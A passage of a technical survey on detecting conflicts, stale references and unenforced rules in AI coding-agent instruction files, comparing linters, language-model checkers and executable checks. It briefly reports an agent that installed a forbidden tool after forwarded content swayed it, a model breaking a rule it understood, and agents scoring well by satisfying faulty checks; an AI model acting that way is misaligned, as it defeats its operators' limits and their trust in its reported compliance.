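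### Numbered priorities

A team could try to order its instructions, as firewalls order their rules, by giving each one an explicit priority. Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Many-Tier Instruction Hierarchy in LLM Agents* with 853 tasks and up to 12 priority levels. Each conflicting instruction had a numbered tag, and the prompt included the rule that the lower number takes precedence. A typical coding task had 12 style instructions, six that should apply and six that higher-priority instructions should override.

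The best model, Gemini 3.1 Pro, completed 42.7% of the tasks correctly, and GPT-5.4 completed 39.4%. Human checks of the benchmark suggest that at least 80% was possible. Newer models may do better. More reasoning helped considerably, raising GPT-5.4's score on the coding tasks from 15.5% with no reasoning to 60.9% at the highest reasoning setting.

A single wrong choice failed the whole task. If GPT-5.4's mistakes at the highest setting were independent and all concerned the six style instructions, it would have followed each one about 92% of the time (0.92⁶ ≈ 0.61). That rate is acceptable for a preference about quotation marks but too low for a rule about deleting data.

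Zhang and colleagues also kept the number of applicable instructions constant and varied the conflicts. Accuracy was 7 to 24 percentage points lower in the version with 12 levels and up to 11 conflicts than in the version with six levels and no conflicts. Replacing the ranks with scores, where the highest score wins, also lowered accuracy on the coding tasks by about eight points each for GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6, though the order of priority was the same.

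An instruction file rarely needs 12 priority levels, but even two were not fully reliable. Laddha and colleagues could rule out that any of their models respected two declared levels in as many as 95% of replies. If a team knows that two lines conflict, rewriting them is safer than ranking them. For example, the team could combine them into "Fix failing tests without asking, unless the fix changes src/core", so that the model no longer has to choose which line takes priority.

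### Checking 741 pairs

Before a team can rewrite conflicting lines, it has to find them. The obvious method is to compare every instruction with every other. A file with n instructions has n(n − 1)/2 pairs, so the median file in Chakrabarti's data, with 39 instructions, has

39 × 38 / 2 = 741

A checker that wrongly flags 1% of the pairs that don't conflict would raise about seven false alarms for this file. If the file contained one real conflict and the checker found it, only about one warning in eight would be right. After reading several false alarms, a developer may ignore the remaining warnings and miss the real conflict.

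The number of false alarms grows roughly with the square of the number of instructions. A tenth of the files in Chakrabarti's data had more than 131 instructions. A file with 131 has 8,515 pairs, so a checker that wrongly flags 1% of them would produce about 85 false alarms. The checker would have to wrongly flag fewer than about 0.13% of pairs to average less than one false alarm in the median file. Firewall analysis avoids this problem because its comparisons are exact.

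Filters like Mason's could reduce the number of comparisons. If the 39 instructions were divided into eight subjects, seven with five instructions and one with four, comparing only within subjects would leave 76 pairs and less than one expected false alarm. But this would miss conflicts between instructions on different subjects. "Ask before editing src/core" would probably be under architecture and "Fix failing tests without asking" under testing, so the checker would never compare them.

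### Conflicts that no pair reveals

Even a perfect pairwise checker would miss some conflicts. Suppose the ferry-booking project has these three rules:

- Every commit that adds a feature must include a test for it.
- Tests live in the tests folder.
- A commit may change files in only one top-level folder.

Suppose an agent is told to keep tests outside src, to commit each feature together with its test, and to change only one folder per commit. It can follow any two of these instructions, but not all three when it adds a feature to src. Checking every group of three would catch this conflict, but 39 instructions form 9,139 such groups, and an error rate of 1% would produce about 91 false alarms.

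Firewalls have a milder form of the same problem. If one rule accepts ports 1 to 100 and another accepts ports 101 to 200, a later rule that denies ports 50 to 150 never applies, although neither earlier rule covers it alone. The proof by Al-Shaer and colleagues concerns only pairs of rules, so *Aggregating and Deploying Network Access Control Policies* (2008) defines shadowing to include combinations of rules. A program can still compute this broader kind of shadowing exactly.

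Other conflicts appear only in a particular situation. Mason found one in Claude Code's prompt. Of the 21 patterns, it was the only one that supposedly needed a language model to detect. In plan mode, where the agent prepares a plan before changing anything, the prompt restricted the file-editing tools, while the general instructions told the model not to use shell commands for working with files. Each restriction was reasonable, but together they could leave the agent with no permitted way to write a file.

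*Ambient Persuasion in a Deployed AI Agent* (2026) describes an incident with a similar cause. The agent had a general instruction to be resourceful before asking and to improve the system, and a specific instruction, which it had acknowledged, not to install a certain tool. The two conflicted only if installing the tool looked like an improvement. Then the agent received ordinary forwarded content that gave the general instruction more weight, and it acted on that instruction despite the prohibition. Nobody had specified which instruction took priority, and no software enforced the ban.

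## Checking the text of an instruction file

A checker needs something to compare a setting or an instruction with. For conventional settings, this is usually a rule about which values are valid. Engineers write such rules by hand, programs learn them by comparing many installations, SPEX infers them from source code, and language models have recently begun to supply them. Not all of these methods work on prose.

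### Where conventional checkers get their rules

A typical hand-written rule requires a port to be a number from 0 to 65535. Lian, Chen and colleagues (2023) point out in *Configuration Validation with Large Language Models* that even mature projects leave many settings unchecked. A large system has hundreds of settings, and one setting may have to satisfy several requirements.

A program can avoid this work by assuming that most installations are healthy. Wang, Platt and colleagues (2004), in *Automatic Misconfiguration Troubleshooting with PeerPressure*, applied this idea to the registry, the database in which Windows stores settings. PeerPressure works like this:

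1. The user repeats the failure while a tracer records every registry entry that the application reads. These entries are the suspects.
2. PeerPressure replaces the names of users and machines with fixed words, so that it can compare entries from different computers.
3. It looks up the same entries on other machines that run the application.
4. It ranks the suspects by how likely each is to be the cause. The user then tries replacing the top suspect with the most common value, and moves down the list if that doesn't help.

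With t suspects and N other machines, the probability that a particular entry is the cause is

P = (N + c) / (N + c × t + c × m × (t − 1))

Here m is the number of machines with the same value as the faulty one, and c is the number of different values on the other machines plus one. Wang and colleagues illustrate the idea with three suspects and five other machines, for which the formula gives these results:

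| Entry | Faulty machine | Other machines | P |
|---|---|---|---|
| Type of .htc files | Missing | The same value on all five | 64% |
| Last website visited | Yahoo | Five different sites | 48% |
| Type of .jpg files | image/jpeg | image/jpeg on all five | 23% |

The percentages don't add up to 100% because the formula treats each entry separately. The ranking is sensible, since a value that is missing from one machine but present on all the others is more suspicious than a value that differs on every machine. In a test on 20 real faults with data from 87 computers, PeerPressure identified the faulty entry for 12 of them. For the other eight, it shortened the list of suspect entries about a thousandfold.

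EnCore, a later learning tool, also considers the machine a configuration file is on and how the file's settings relate to one another. According to *Software Configuration Learning and Recommendation*, EnCore found 37 previously unknown misconfigurations in 25 public system images (ready-made copies of a whole system) on Amazon's cloud, and 24 in 22 images on a private cloud.

Lian and colleagues' own checker, Ciri, asks a language model whether a configuration file contains mistakes. The prompt includes a few examples of valid and faulty settings, and code from the program that uses the settings. Ciri asks the same question several times and keeps the most common answer. The researchers compared its results on 51 real misconfigurations with those of two other tools:

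| Checker | Source of its rules | Found, of 51 |
|---|---|---|
| Ctest | Software tests that developers wrote | 41 |
| ConfMiner | Patterns learned from configuration files and their history | 27 |
| Ciri, with Claude 3 Opus | Language model | 45 |

Ciri needed less than a minute per file, while Ctest needed between 20 minutes and almost four hours. But in a larger test with artificial errors, only 40% to 60% of the settings that Ciri flagged were actually wrong, depending on the model. Half of the files in that test contained an error. Errors are rarer in ordinary use, so a larger share of the warnings would be false. The models date from 2024 or earlier, and current ones would probably do better.

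Ciri did well on values with the wrong format or range (an average F1 score of 0.8) and badly on two other types of error (0.3). One type involved settings that depend on each other, as when a file set how often HBase should renew its security tokens although secure authentication was off. The other involved settings added or removed in a different version of the software. These errors closely resemble the conflicts and stale lines in instruction files.

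The models also found more errors and raised more false alarms for widely discussed settings than for obscure ones. A private project's conventions are among the most obscure.

A more recent study, *Towards Secure Cloud-Native Computing* (2026), found that a language model detected more misconfigurations than several rule-based tools did in files for Kubernetes, a system that runs software across many machines. The difficult cases had loosely structured syntax, and their effect on security depended on how the software was deployed.

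### What carries over to prose

Comparing installations is of little use for instruction files. PeerPressure needs the same setting from many machines. Like EnCore, it was designed for settings with names and values, so *ConfEx* (2020) had to convert text files into that form before such tools could check them. An instruction file has no named values to extract. Even if a program could determine from ten thousand instruction files that most projects use npm, the ferry-booking project's "never npm" would not be a mistake. Comparison might work for text that many projects share, such as the block that Next.js inserts, because an outdated copy would differ from the others.

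Hand-written rules can check the parts of an instruction file that have a fixed form, such as paths, commands and the headers of rule files. A language model can read any sentence, but it needs the code to check whether the sentence is true. EnCore's approach of checking a file against its surroundings therefore transfers best to instruction files, because their surroundings are in the same repository.

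### Looking up names in two snapshots

The cheapest useful check is to look up what the file names. Treude and Baltes did this with DOCER, an existing program for READMEs and wikis, which they left unchanged. They drew a random sample of 356 repositories from Galster and colleagues' dataset and followed these steps:

1. Download the repository with its history.
2. Use DOCER's search patterns to extract anything in the current instruction file that looks like a code element, such as a function, a constant or a path.
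3. Search for each one in the code as it was when the instruction file first appeared, ignoring READMEs and other instruction files.
4. Repeat the search in the current code.
5. Classify a name as stale if it was in the code then and is missing now, and as valid if it is there now. Discard names that are in neither snapshot.

The program extracted 29,454 names and found 18,048 of them in the older code. Of these, 230 (1.3%) had since disappeared. They were in 82 repositories (23.0% of the sample), half of which had only one. One of the researchers inspected 50 of the 230 and judged 32 (64%) stale, 12 false alarms and 6 unclear. In one of the stale cases, an instruction file in dagu, a job scheduler, still named a function, runDAGs, that had apparently been renamed in a rewrite.

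Two biases affect the 23.0% figure in opposite directions. The first makes stale references look rarer than they are. If a team writes a new function, mentions it in a later edit of the instruction file and then deletes it, the function is in neither snapshot, so the program discards it. This could hide many cases, since developers edit most instruction files after creating them. Ghimire and Damian avoided the problem by following each path from the commit that added it to the file.

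The second bias makes stale references look more common. DOCER's patterns also match ordinary English words, and DOCER counts a word as stale if it once appeared in the code but no longer does. If 64% of the 230 flagged references are genuinely stale, that is about 147, or 0.8% of the references found in the older code. The share of affected repositories is harder to correct, because a repository with several warnings counts if any of them is right. Treude and Baltes treat the 23.0% as evidence that the method works, not as a precise estimate of how common the problem is.

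The method also ignores any name that was never in the code, including names that were wrong when written. Ghimire and Damian estimate that it therefore misses more than half of all wrong paths. But it also raises fewer false alarms, because most of the paths that had never existed were not real errors.

A team can run this check automatically on every change, using only the search command built into Git.

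### Linters for instruction files

A linter is a program that looks for known faults in a text without running anything. Developers have published several for instruction files, and most check paths and commands. agents-lint's *Your AGENTS.md is probably lying* lists checks for missing paths, missing npm scripts and inconsistencies between files. ctxlint also looks for passwords and other secrets, and for build tools that don't fit the project, such as Rust's cargo in a JavaScript repository. *Built a small CLI to detect AGENTS.md drift* describes an agents-doctor command that shows which instruction files apply to a given folder and marks conflicts between them, for example over the package manager.

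Other linters serve different purposes. agent-sh's agnix has 454 rules covering instruction files, skills, hooks and other configuration for many tools. BouncerFox scans Claude Code's files for security and compliance problems without sending them anywhere. Chakrabarti blames the growth of instruction files on maintainers forgetting why they changed them, and fatcheck can address this by reminding a maintainer to record the reason for a change.

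None of these projects appears to have published its linter's precision on real files. agnix comes closest, with a command that tests its rules against labelled cases. ctxlint's developer, Reddy, tried an early eight-rule version on eight repositories and asked users to report false alarms.

Without such measurements, a good result from a linter means little. agents-lint scores each file out of 100, and in its own example a CLAUDE.md loses points for having no section on testing, even though that omission may not be a fault.

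*λ_A* (Liu, 2026) studied a related kind of file, using 835 agent configurations from GitHub. These are structured files, rather than prose, that define an agent's model, tools and prompt for frameworks such as CrewAI. Liu's linter found at least one error in 786 of them (94.1%), such as a missing model or no tool for ending the agent's loop.

Liu then checked 50 of these errors, excluding those in CrewAI's files, by searching the repositories by hand. Of these, 27 were real, a precision of 54% (95% interval 40% to 67%). In the other 23, the missing information was in the project's Python code or in an environment variable, a setting stored outside the files. Warnings about an empty prompt were correct only 39% of the time, because many projects write the prompt in Python.

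When Liu planted 42 errors in ten working configurations, the linter found all of them and raised no false alarms, so its rules were not at fault. When a second program also read the Python code, precision on the same 50 warnings rose to 96%. On a larger sample of 175, precision rose from 51% to 100%, but Liu describes checking only the first 50 by hand, so 96% is the safer figure.

An instruction file depends even more on what is outside it, because most of its descriptions are about the code. A linter that reads only the file can check its length or headers, but not whether its descriptions are true.

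False alarms matter more if the harness acts on them. *Harness Engineering* (2026), a study of the source code of eleven coding agents, describes one called Hermes that scans every instruction file for signs of prompt injection and blocks the whole file if it finds any. A false alarm from an ordinary linter wastes a developer's time, but one from this scan would block every instruction in the file.

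### Checks triggered by a code change

Some instructions are wrong even though everything they name exists. The README of youtube-dl, a program for downloading videos, gave `youtube-dl -U` as the command for updating it. In February 2023 a change at YouTube broke the program. The developers fixed the code the next day but published no new release, so users who ran the update command got a message that they already had the latest version. Over the next three and a half months, 518 of the 670 problems users reported were about this fault. Gao, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *Does My README File Need To Be Updated?*, argue that a check triggered by the fix could have alerted the developers to the outdated advice.

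Baek, Krampf and Pradel (2026), in *READU*, built a checker that runs on each commit. It covers READMEs, installation guides and similar documents:

1. A language model reads the change and discards it if it is unlikely to make any documentation wrong. Commits that edit the documentation itself always go through.
2. One agent searches the repository for documentation that contradicts the new code. A second compares the documentation with outside facts, for example by opening links or looking up packages.
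3. Another call to the model removes duplicates and unconvincing warnings.
4. For each remaining warning, an agent writes a correction.

In one case, a Linux commit renamed a field from mmap to mmap_prepare. READU found a guide that still used the old name and corrected it, and the Linux developers accepted the correction.

Baek and colleagues ran READU on 1,000 recent commits from each of six large projects, using DeepSeek V4 Flash, an inexpensive model. READU raised 325 warnings, of which 244 (75%) were right, and 217 of its corrections were good. It cost less than a cent per commit on average, mainly because the first step discarded 70% of commits. OpenAI's general code reviewer, running on the same model, found 64 errors, and 63% of its warnings were right.

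DOCER found no real errors in these commits, although it had flagged nearly a quarter of Treude and Baltes' repositories. Treude and Baltes counted every reference that had disappeared since the file was created, while Baek and colleagues counted only errors that a particular commit had introduced. Few commits remove a name from the code completely.

Most of READU's 81 false alarms were not simple misreadings of the code:

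| Cause of the false alarm | Number |
|---|---|
| The problem was older than the commit | 32 |
| The agent misread the code or its context | 18 |
| The documentation was incomplete on purpose | 14 |
| The difference in wording or syntax was harmless | 12 |
| The outside evidence was wrong or incomplete | 5 |

Many of the 32 older problems may be real errors that a maintainer would want to fix. Counting them all as correct would raise the precision to 85%. But because READU is designed to exclude them, a team would first need to check the whole file for existing errors.

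READU does not check a top-level AGENTS.md or CLAUDE.md, because neither name is on its list of documentation files. Adding them would be easy, and the method should work well for descriptions. If the ferry-booking team renamed src/core, an agent could search the instruction files for the old name in the same way.

Rules would be harder for a checker like READU. Suppose somebody commits a package-lock.json, a file that npm creates, to the ferry-booking project. This contradicts "Install packages with pnpm, never npm", so the checker could reasonably raise a warning. But its repair step defaults to changing the documentation, so it might propose allowing npm when the mistake was in the commit.

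### Why a person has to review the warnings

Even an accurate checker raises many false alarms when real errors are rare. Gao and colleagues tested a model-based checker on 25,511 pull requests from 714 repositories. The checker flags pull requests that call for a README update and lists the affected paragraphs, with reasons. Fewer than 1% of pull requests normally come with a README update. The best version of the checker found half of those that did, and the researchers estimate that 28% of its warnings would be right if updates were as rare as they normally are.

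Even 28% precision requires a low false-positive rate when so few pull requests need an update. If exactly 1% of pull requests needed an update and the checker found half of them, it could wrongly flag only about 1.3% of the rest to reach that precision. A developer would look at fewer than four warnings to find each useful one, far less work than checking every pull request.

The 28% may also be too low, because the researchers counted a warning as wrong whenever the developers had not updated the README, and some of these warnings were about updates that the developers had overlooked. Among the warnings counted as wrong that the researchers could match to a later README edit, 21.5% were about overlooked updates, or 6.1% on the strictest reading.

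Reducing false alarms usually means missing more errors. READU's step for removing unconvincing warnings cut false alarms from 180 to 81, but it also cut the number of real errors found from 275 to 244. *Probabilistic Agents in Deterministic Audits* (2026) found larger differences between models when it tested how well they could identify which parts of an IT system depend on which others, for audits under a German security standard. Claude 4.5 Haiku found 70.1% of the dependencies, but only 43.6% of those it reported were real. GPT-4o mini was right about 69.1% of the dependencies it reported, but it found only 35.7% of the real ones. Newer models may strike a better balance between false alarms and missed dependencies.

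The model in dos Santos and colleagues' study was much less precise at flagging conflicting instructions than at flagging repeated style rules, and comparing every pair of instructions increases the number of false alarms.

A model's explanation helps a reviewer, but it can be wrong even when the warning is right. Lian and colleagues read 740 explanations of errors that Ciri had correctly identified and found 6.1% of them misleading.

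Automatic corrections can also introduce errors. Of READU's 244 corrections, 16 were wrong, including two that removed or weakened useful text, and the researchers could not verify another 11. A bad correction in a README misleads the people who read it, but one in an instruction file would reach the agent in every later session, so a person should approve each change. Treude and Baltes suggest using an ordinary program for detection and a language model only to propose the replacement, which at least ensures that the original name has disappeared.

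### Clear, consistent and wrong

Suppose the ferry-booking team starts running an agent overnight, when nobody is there to answer questions. If the agent needs a new package, the instruction "Ask before adding a new dependency" now makes it stop and wait until morning. Checks for unclear wording, missing paths or conflicting lines would find nothing wrong with this instruction.

No check of the text would find this fault, because nothing in the repository contradicts the instruction. A language model might suggest that there is a problem if somebody told it about the overnight runs. Even then it could not tell whether the rule was wrong, because the team might prefer a delay to an unapproved package, and neither the file nor the code states which the team prefers.

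The same limit applies to ordinary settings, where about half of the parameter mistakes in Yin and colleagues' sample involved legal values. Nobody seems to have measured the equivalent share for instruction files. To measure it, researchers would have to ask the people who wrote the instructions what they intended, or watch what agents do with the instructions.

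## Turning instructions into programs that check them

Some configuration errors stay hidden because the software doesn't use the setting until something goes wrong. *Early Detection of Configuration Errors to Reduce Failure Damage* (Xu, Jin and colleagues, 2016) calls these latent errors. At a large American storage company, they made up 47.6% of customers' configuration problems but 75% of the high-severity ones.

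A Squid user once gave the wrong path for a helper program that Squid needs only when it starts a new log file. Squid ran normally for days, then hung for more than seven hours, and the diagnosis took 48 hours. In HDFS, Hadoop's file system, a typo in a timeout setting can go unnoticed until the main server fails. The standby server then can't take over, and the whole service goes down.

Xu and colleagues examined 182 settings for error handling, backup and recovery in six systems. For 37 of them, the system could start with an error in the setting that would surface only later.

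### Trying out a setting at startup

Their tool, PCHECK, makes a program try out its settings before it needs them:

1. A developer specifies how the program reads its settings and where startup ends. This took 31 lines for MySQL and at most seven for each of the other systems.
2. PCHECK follows each setting through the code and copies the instructions that use it, along with any other values they need.
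3. It replaces instructions that would change anything. Where the original code opens a log file for writing, the copy only tests whether the program would be allowed to.
4. The copies run at the end of startup. If one of them hits an error, PCHECK reports the setting.

PCHECK caught 44 of 58 latent errors, but 37 of the 58 had inspired its design. The other 21 came from past failures and are a better test, and PCHECK caught 15 of them (71%). The checks added less than a second to startup.

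On 830 configuration files from mailing lists and forums, PCHECK reported 282 errors and raised three false alarms. Two thirds of the errors depended on the machine where the files were checked, such as a path that didn't exist there. Many of those settings were probably correct on their owners' machines, so the 282 errors shouldn't all be counted as users' mistakes.

PCHECK needs no list of rules, because the code that uses a setting already determines which values work. In an instruction file, the closest equivalent to such settings is commands. Suppose the ferry-booking project's file gives `pnpm run rollback` for undoing a bad release. That line may go unused for a year, but a script could check after every change that the project still defines a rollback command. No existing code uses a rule such as "never npm", so somebody has to write the check for it.

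### From a sentence to a check

Sharma (2026), in *ContextCov*, used language models to write such checks automatically. The system works like this:

1. ContextCov parses the instruction file into a tree of headings, so that each instruction keeps its scope. In Sharma's example, "Use pytest" is under "Testing", which is under "Backend".
2. A model rewrites the instruction so that it makes sense alone: "For backend testing, use the pytest framework for all unit and integration tests." Without the headings, the check might also require pytest for the front end.
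3. A model sorts the rewritten instruction into one of four kinds, shown in the table below.
4. Claude Code writes a Python program for each check, or a set of review criteria if the instruction requires judgement. Developers can read and edit the results.
5. The checks run while an agent works. Each violation goes back to the agent with the rule it broke, and the agent tries again.

| Kind of instruction | Example | How ContextCov checks it | Checks |
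|---|---|---|---|
| Command | Never use `npm run compile` | Intercepts the command and refuses to run it | 296 |
| Source code | Prefer `async/await` to `then` | Searches the parsed code for the pattern | 241 |
| Architecture | The interface must not import the database layer | Builds a map of imports and searches it | 158 |
| Judgement | Do not use another component's storage keys | Asks a model, which can only warn | 93 |

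The rewriting step can change the meaning. "Use pytest" doesn't mention integration tests, and a team might run those with another tool.

ContextCov also interprets ambiguous rules strictly. It takes "Use pnpm" as a ban on npm and two other package managers throughout the project. Sharma argues that developers will notice a check that blocks too much and can then clarify the instruction, whereas violations that a lenient check misses accumulate unnoticed. This argument is good when somebody is watching the agent, but weaker when the agent runs unattended overnight.

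### Compliance, task success and cost

Sharma tested ContextCov on 300 bug-fixing tasks from twelve Python projects. The tasks use old versions of the projects that had no instruction files, so a model generated instruction files from the projects' documentation and tool settings. ContextCov turned these files into the 788 checks counted above.

The checks flagged 5,435 possible violations in the existing code. People reviewed 384 of these and judged 82.8% to be real. The 82.8% excludes the 296 command checks, which have nothing to examine until an agent runs a command. Sharma gives no estimate of how many violations the checks missed.

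The agent, running GPT-5.2, then did every task in three ways: with the instruction file alone, with the file plus comments from a second model that compared the agent's changes with the file (model reflection), and with the file plus ContextCov's checks. With either kind of feedback, the agent had up to five rounds to correct its work.

| | Instruction file alone | Model reflection | ContextCov |
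|---|---|---|---|
| Final changes with no violations | 67.0% | 50.3% | 88.3% |
| Tasks solved | 53.0% | 52.3% | 57.3% |
| Mean time per task | 328 seconds | 461 seconds | 422 seconds |
| Mean model input for feedback | None | 19,455 characters | 6,292 characters |

The evidence that ContextCov helps the agent solve more tasks is tentative. With ContextCov, the agent solved 22 tasks that it failed with the file alone, but failed nine that it solved with the file alone. A difference this large would be unlikely by chance in a single comparison (p = 0.031), but Sharma made three comparisons without correcting for that. The results do suggest that strict checks didn't make the agent worse at fixing bugs overall.

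The average task was 29% slower with ContextCov than with the file alone, but ContextCov's feedback cost less than model reflection. Neither comparison includes generating the 788 checks.

### The same checks gave the feedback and the score

The 88.3% is weaker evidence than it looks, because the same checks guided the agent and scored its work. It shows that an agent can pass checks that report its mistakes. If a check implements an instruction incorrectly, the agent scores higher by satisfying the check than by following the instruction.

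Sharma also asked the model from the reflection runs to judge all the final changes. It found nothing wrong with 30.1% of those made with ContextCov and 29.2% of those made with the instruction file alone. Sharma suggests that this model objects to different things from those the checks enforce. That may be true, but the model was judging against the same instruction file, and its verdicts don't independently support the gain.

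The 50.3% for model reflection is doubtful for another reason. According to ContextCov's checks, 151 of the 300 changes in the reflection runs were clean, and the average was 1.01 violations per change. The paper gives the same two figures for the model's own verdicts on those changes. This could be a coincidence or a copying error. If it is an error, there may be no evidence that reflection made the agent less compliant.

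In *Correct Code, Broken Contributions?*, Dang, Goh and colleagues (2026) compiled 823 checks from the contribution policies of the same twelve projects and used them only to score agents, not to give them feedback. The agents broke 43.1% of the policies that applied to their tasks. These tasks also required commits and pull requests, so the figure isn't directly comparable with Sharma's. Scoring ContextCov's changes with these checks would be a fairer test of whether it improves compliance.

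Zhou, Guo and colleagues (2026) provide better evidence that checks help. In *TellOnce*, they studied corrections that users had given to coding agents. They hand-labelled 29 requirements in 19 tasks and built the agents' rules from other records. Six models met an average of 31.6% of the requirements with no rules, 55.0% with all the rules in prose, and 70.1% with relevant rules that had explicit criteria and checks. The test is small, but its scoring is more independent than Sharma's.

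### Is the rule true, and did the agent obey it?

Running an import check on the whole repository shows whether the existing code follows the rule, while running it only on an agent's changes shows whether the agent followed it.

If an agent fixes one bug and then receives every old violation in the project as feedback, it may start rewriting code nobody asked it to touch.

Checking only the final code also misses some violations. Dang and colleagues found that about half of the violations occurred before the agent prepared its final commit, for example when it ran tests the wrong way. Detecting these requires a record of the agent's actions.

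Suppose the ferry-booking team wants to replace moment, a library for handling dates, and adds the rule "Do not import moment; use src/core/dates". The team runs an import check the same day and finds nine imports of moment in three files. Without the check, the team might not have noticed them. Ghimire and Damian confirmed that existing code broke 18% of dependency rules on the day developers wrote them.

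The team should first read some of the nine results, because the check itself may misstate the rule, as some of Ghimire and Damian's did. If the imports are real and the team plans to remove them gradually, it can record them as exceptions:

```
rule:    do not import moment; use src/core/dates
reason:  the two date libraries disagreed on arrival times
existing imports:
  src/web/timetable.ts   4
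  src/web/tickets.ts     3
  src/core/refunds.ts    2
```

From then on, the check compares each file with its recorded number:

| Event | Imports found | Imports recorded | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| The team writes the rule | 9 | 0 | Fails: the code already breaks the rule |
| The team records the old imports | 9 | 9 | Passes |
| An agent imports moment in a new file | 10 | 9 | Fails and names the file |
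| The agent removes that import | 9 | 9 | Passes |
| A developer converts timetable.ts | 5 | 9 | Fails until someone updates the list |

The last failure keeps the list from going stale. Without it, an agent could put four imports back into timetable.ts and still pass the check.

The instruction file should mention the exceptions too, so that an agent that finds an old import knows the ban still applies.

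### How many instructions a program can check

No study has measured this for all the instructions in ordinary instruction files, but three have measured it for narrower groups of rules.

| Study | What the researchers counted | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Dang and colleagues | Contribution policies that they compiled into checks | 47% (823 of 1,759) |
| Ghimire and Damian | Sentences stating dependency rules that a program could test | 49% (176 of 357) |
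| Yan | Security rules that a built-in control in Claude Code can enforce | 4.4% to about 16% |

Dang and colleagues left out rules outside the agent's control, as well as advice. Two reviewers examined 150 of the team's checks and accepted 87.2%. If that rate holds for the rest, working checks cover about 41% of the original policies.

The much lower share comes from *When "Do Not" Is Not Deny* (Yan, 2026), which studied security rules in 481 public CLAUDE.md files and counted only controls that a developer can switch on without writing code, such as permissions. The share depends on how closely a control has to match the rule, and is 4.4% when only complete matches count. For example, Claude Code's permissions can fully enforce "never run npm publish" but not "run npm publish only when cutting a release", because a permission that blocks the command would also block it during a release.

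Even that may surprise developers, because a rule's wording doesn't show whether it has a matching control. In a rougher classification by a language model, 23% of the security rules with "never" had a matching control, compared with 19% of those with "do not".

In Sharma's data, only 93 of the 788 checks (12%) required judgement. The share is probably higher in real files, because the model that generated the instruction files looked for explicit rules.

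### What to move, and where

A rule is worth moving out of prose if a program can decide it reliably and breaking it matters. These are sensible places for some common rules:

| Instruction | Better place | What the tool can't decide |
|---|---|---|
| Indent with two spaces | Formatter | Nothing |
| Do not import moment | Linter, with recorded exceptions | Whether the replacement is used well |
| Never run `npm install` | Permission that blocks the command | Nothing, for that exact command |
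| Use the standard commit format | Git hook | Whether the message is accurate |
| Run the tests before finishing | Hook when the agent stops | Whether the tests are good enough |
| Never commit passwords | Secret scanner | Whether an unusual string is a password |
| Ask before adding a new dependency | Permission that asks before `pnpm add` | Whether the agent added one by editing a file |

Many projects could use such checks. Zarzycki found that 49.7% of repositories had rules about verifying work before declaring it finished. Among files with rules on commit messages, 36.7% require Conventional Commits, a format that a short program can check. But few teams seem to use permissions. Madatha found permissions in under 1% of agents' configuration files, compared with 33% of GitHub Actions workflows, although the program that searched for them was unreliable.

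Ready-made linters cover only some of these rules. Of Dang and colleagues' 823 policies from twelve projects, only 12 resembled a policy in another project. Some were opposites, such as Django requiring an issue number in commit messages and Flask forbidding one. Custom checks also need upkeep. The average policy had 12 words, but its check had 43 lines of code, plus 21 lines of tests.

Testing the checks is worthwhile because a broken check can give the same results as perfect compliance. Dang and colleagues tested each check on one case that follows the policy, one that breaks it and one to which it doesn't apply. Zhou and colleagues also had a separate model label such examples without seeing the expected answers. They activated a check only if the labels matched those answers and the check gave the right result every time. If a rule was clear but no check for it passed, they kept the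 rule as prose guidance.

A check may also never run. *Rebuild Dossier* (2026) describes a model that showed it understood a rule and then broke it. The project moved two rules into hooks that block edits to certain files. An inactive hook produces no error, so the project later made one hook record the time and a running count whenever it fires. This record lets anyone confirm that the hooks were active in a given session.

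Dos Santos and colleagues point out that once a formatter enforces a style rule, the line in the instruction file is usually unnecessary. A rule that affects how the agent plans its work should stay in the file even if a check enforces it. Otherwise the agent might design a feature around the moment library and learn of the ban only when the check fails.

An enforced rule can still be wrong. If the team switches from pnpm back to npm and forgets to update the permission, every installation will fail. But the failure is visible, so somebody will probably fix it.

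### Rules that have to stay in prose

Some rules depend on facts that the harness can't observe. One rule in Yan's examples lets an agent delete a team of other agents only after all of them have shut down, which Claude Code's permissions can't verify. Other rules, such as "keep functions small" or a ban on logging customers' secrets, require somebody to decide what counts as small or as a secret.

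Madatha argues that a control on a language model must itself be an ordinary program, because another model would be just as unpredictable. This makes sense for blocking dangerous commands, but applying it to every rule would leave rules that need judgement unchecked. As a compromise, ContextCov lets a model warn when those rules are broken, but not block anything.

*ZORO* (2026) requires the agent to supply evidence, such as a unit test, for each strict rule before it can complete a step. This gives a reviewer something specific to inspect. But the agent chooses the evidence itself, so if it has misunderstood the rule, its test may repeat the mistake.

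## Testing what an instruction does and releasing changes in stages

Executable checks show whether an agent obeyed a rule, but not whether the rule improved its work or whether the agent would have done the same without it. Finding that out requires running the agent with and without the rule and comparing the results. Engineers test conventional settings similarly, by running the software with the new value and watching what it does.

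Xu and Legunsen (2019), in *Configuration Testing*, illustrate the difference between validating a setting and testing it with an HDFS setting that names a login key. One server uses the key to reach another and shut it out after a failure. A validator can check that the key file exists, is readable and has the right format, while a test tries to log in with it. They also cite a figure from Facebook, where 22% of the incidents caused by configuration came from valid changes that triggered bugs in the code, which no rule about permitted values would have caught.

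### Running existing tests with new values

Large systems already have thousands of tests, but most run with fixed or default settings. Sun, Cheng and colleagues (2020), in *Testing Configuration Changes in Context to Prevent Production Failures*, reused them to test the settings that operators plan to deploy:

1. They changed how each system reads its settings, so that the tests take values from a file the researchers control.
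2. They tried several valid values for each setting. If a test passed only with the value its author had assumed, they stopped using that test for that setting.
3. When an operator proposes a change, their tool runs only the tests that use the changed settings, with the new values filled in.

The conversion produced 7,974 tests for five systems, including Hadoop and HBase. The researchers reproduced 64 failures that users had reported. Wrong settings caused 51 of these failures, and valid settings that exposed bugs caused the other 13. The converted tests caught 51 of the 64 failures, and 62 after the researchers made small edits to 11 tests. The researchers estimated that PCHECK could have caught at most 41. Catching 51 of 64 is the safer forecast, because the researchers already knew which settings had failed when they edited the tests.

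They also planted 1,055 errors, and the tests missed 300:

| Why the tests missed the error | Number |
|---|---|
| No test brought out its effect | 184 |
| The software corrected the value | 48 |
| A test brought out the effect but did not check for it | 42 |
| The software hid the consequences | 26 |

Three quarters of the misses were therefore due to gaps in the tests. Some of these errors only slowed the system down, and few projects test for that.

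### Planting errors on purpose

Li, Jia and colleagues (2021), in *Challenges and Opportunities*, compared three ways of generating wrong values for 1,166 settings in six servers. They counted a setting as vulnerable if a wrong value made the server fail while running or fail without identifying the error.

| Source of the wrong value | Errors planted | Vulnerable settings found | Found per 1,000 errors |
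|---|---|---|---|
| A random string | 1,166 | 12 | 10 |
| A change to the existing value | 5,830 | 15 | 3 |
| A violation of a known requirement | 3,006 | 23 | 8 |

The third method found the most, but collecting the requirements took about 27 hours of work.

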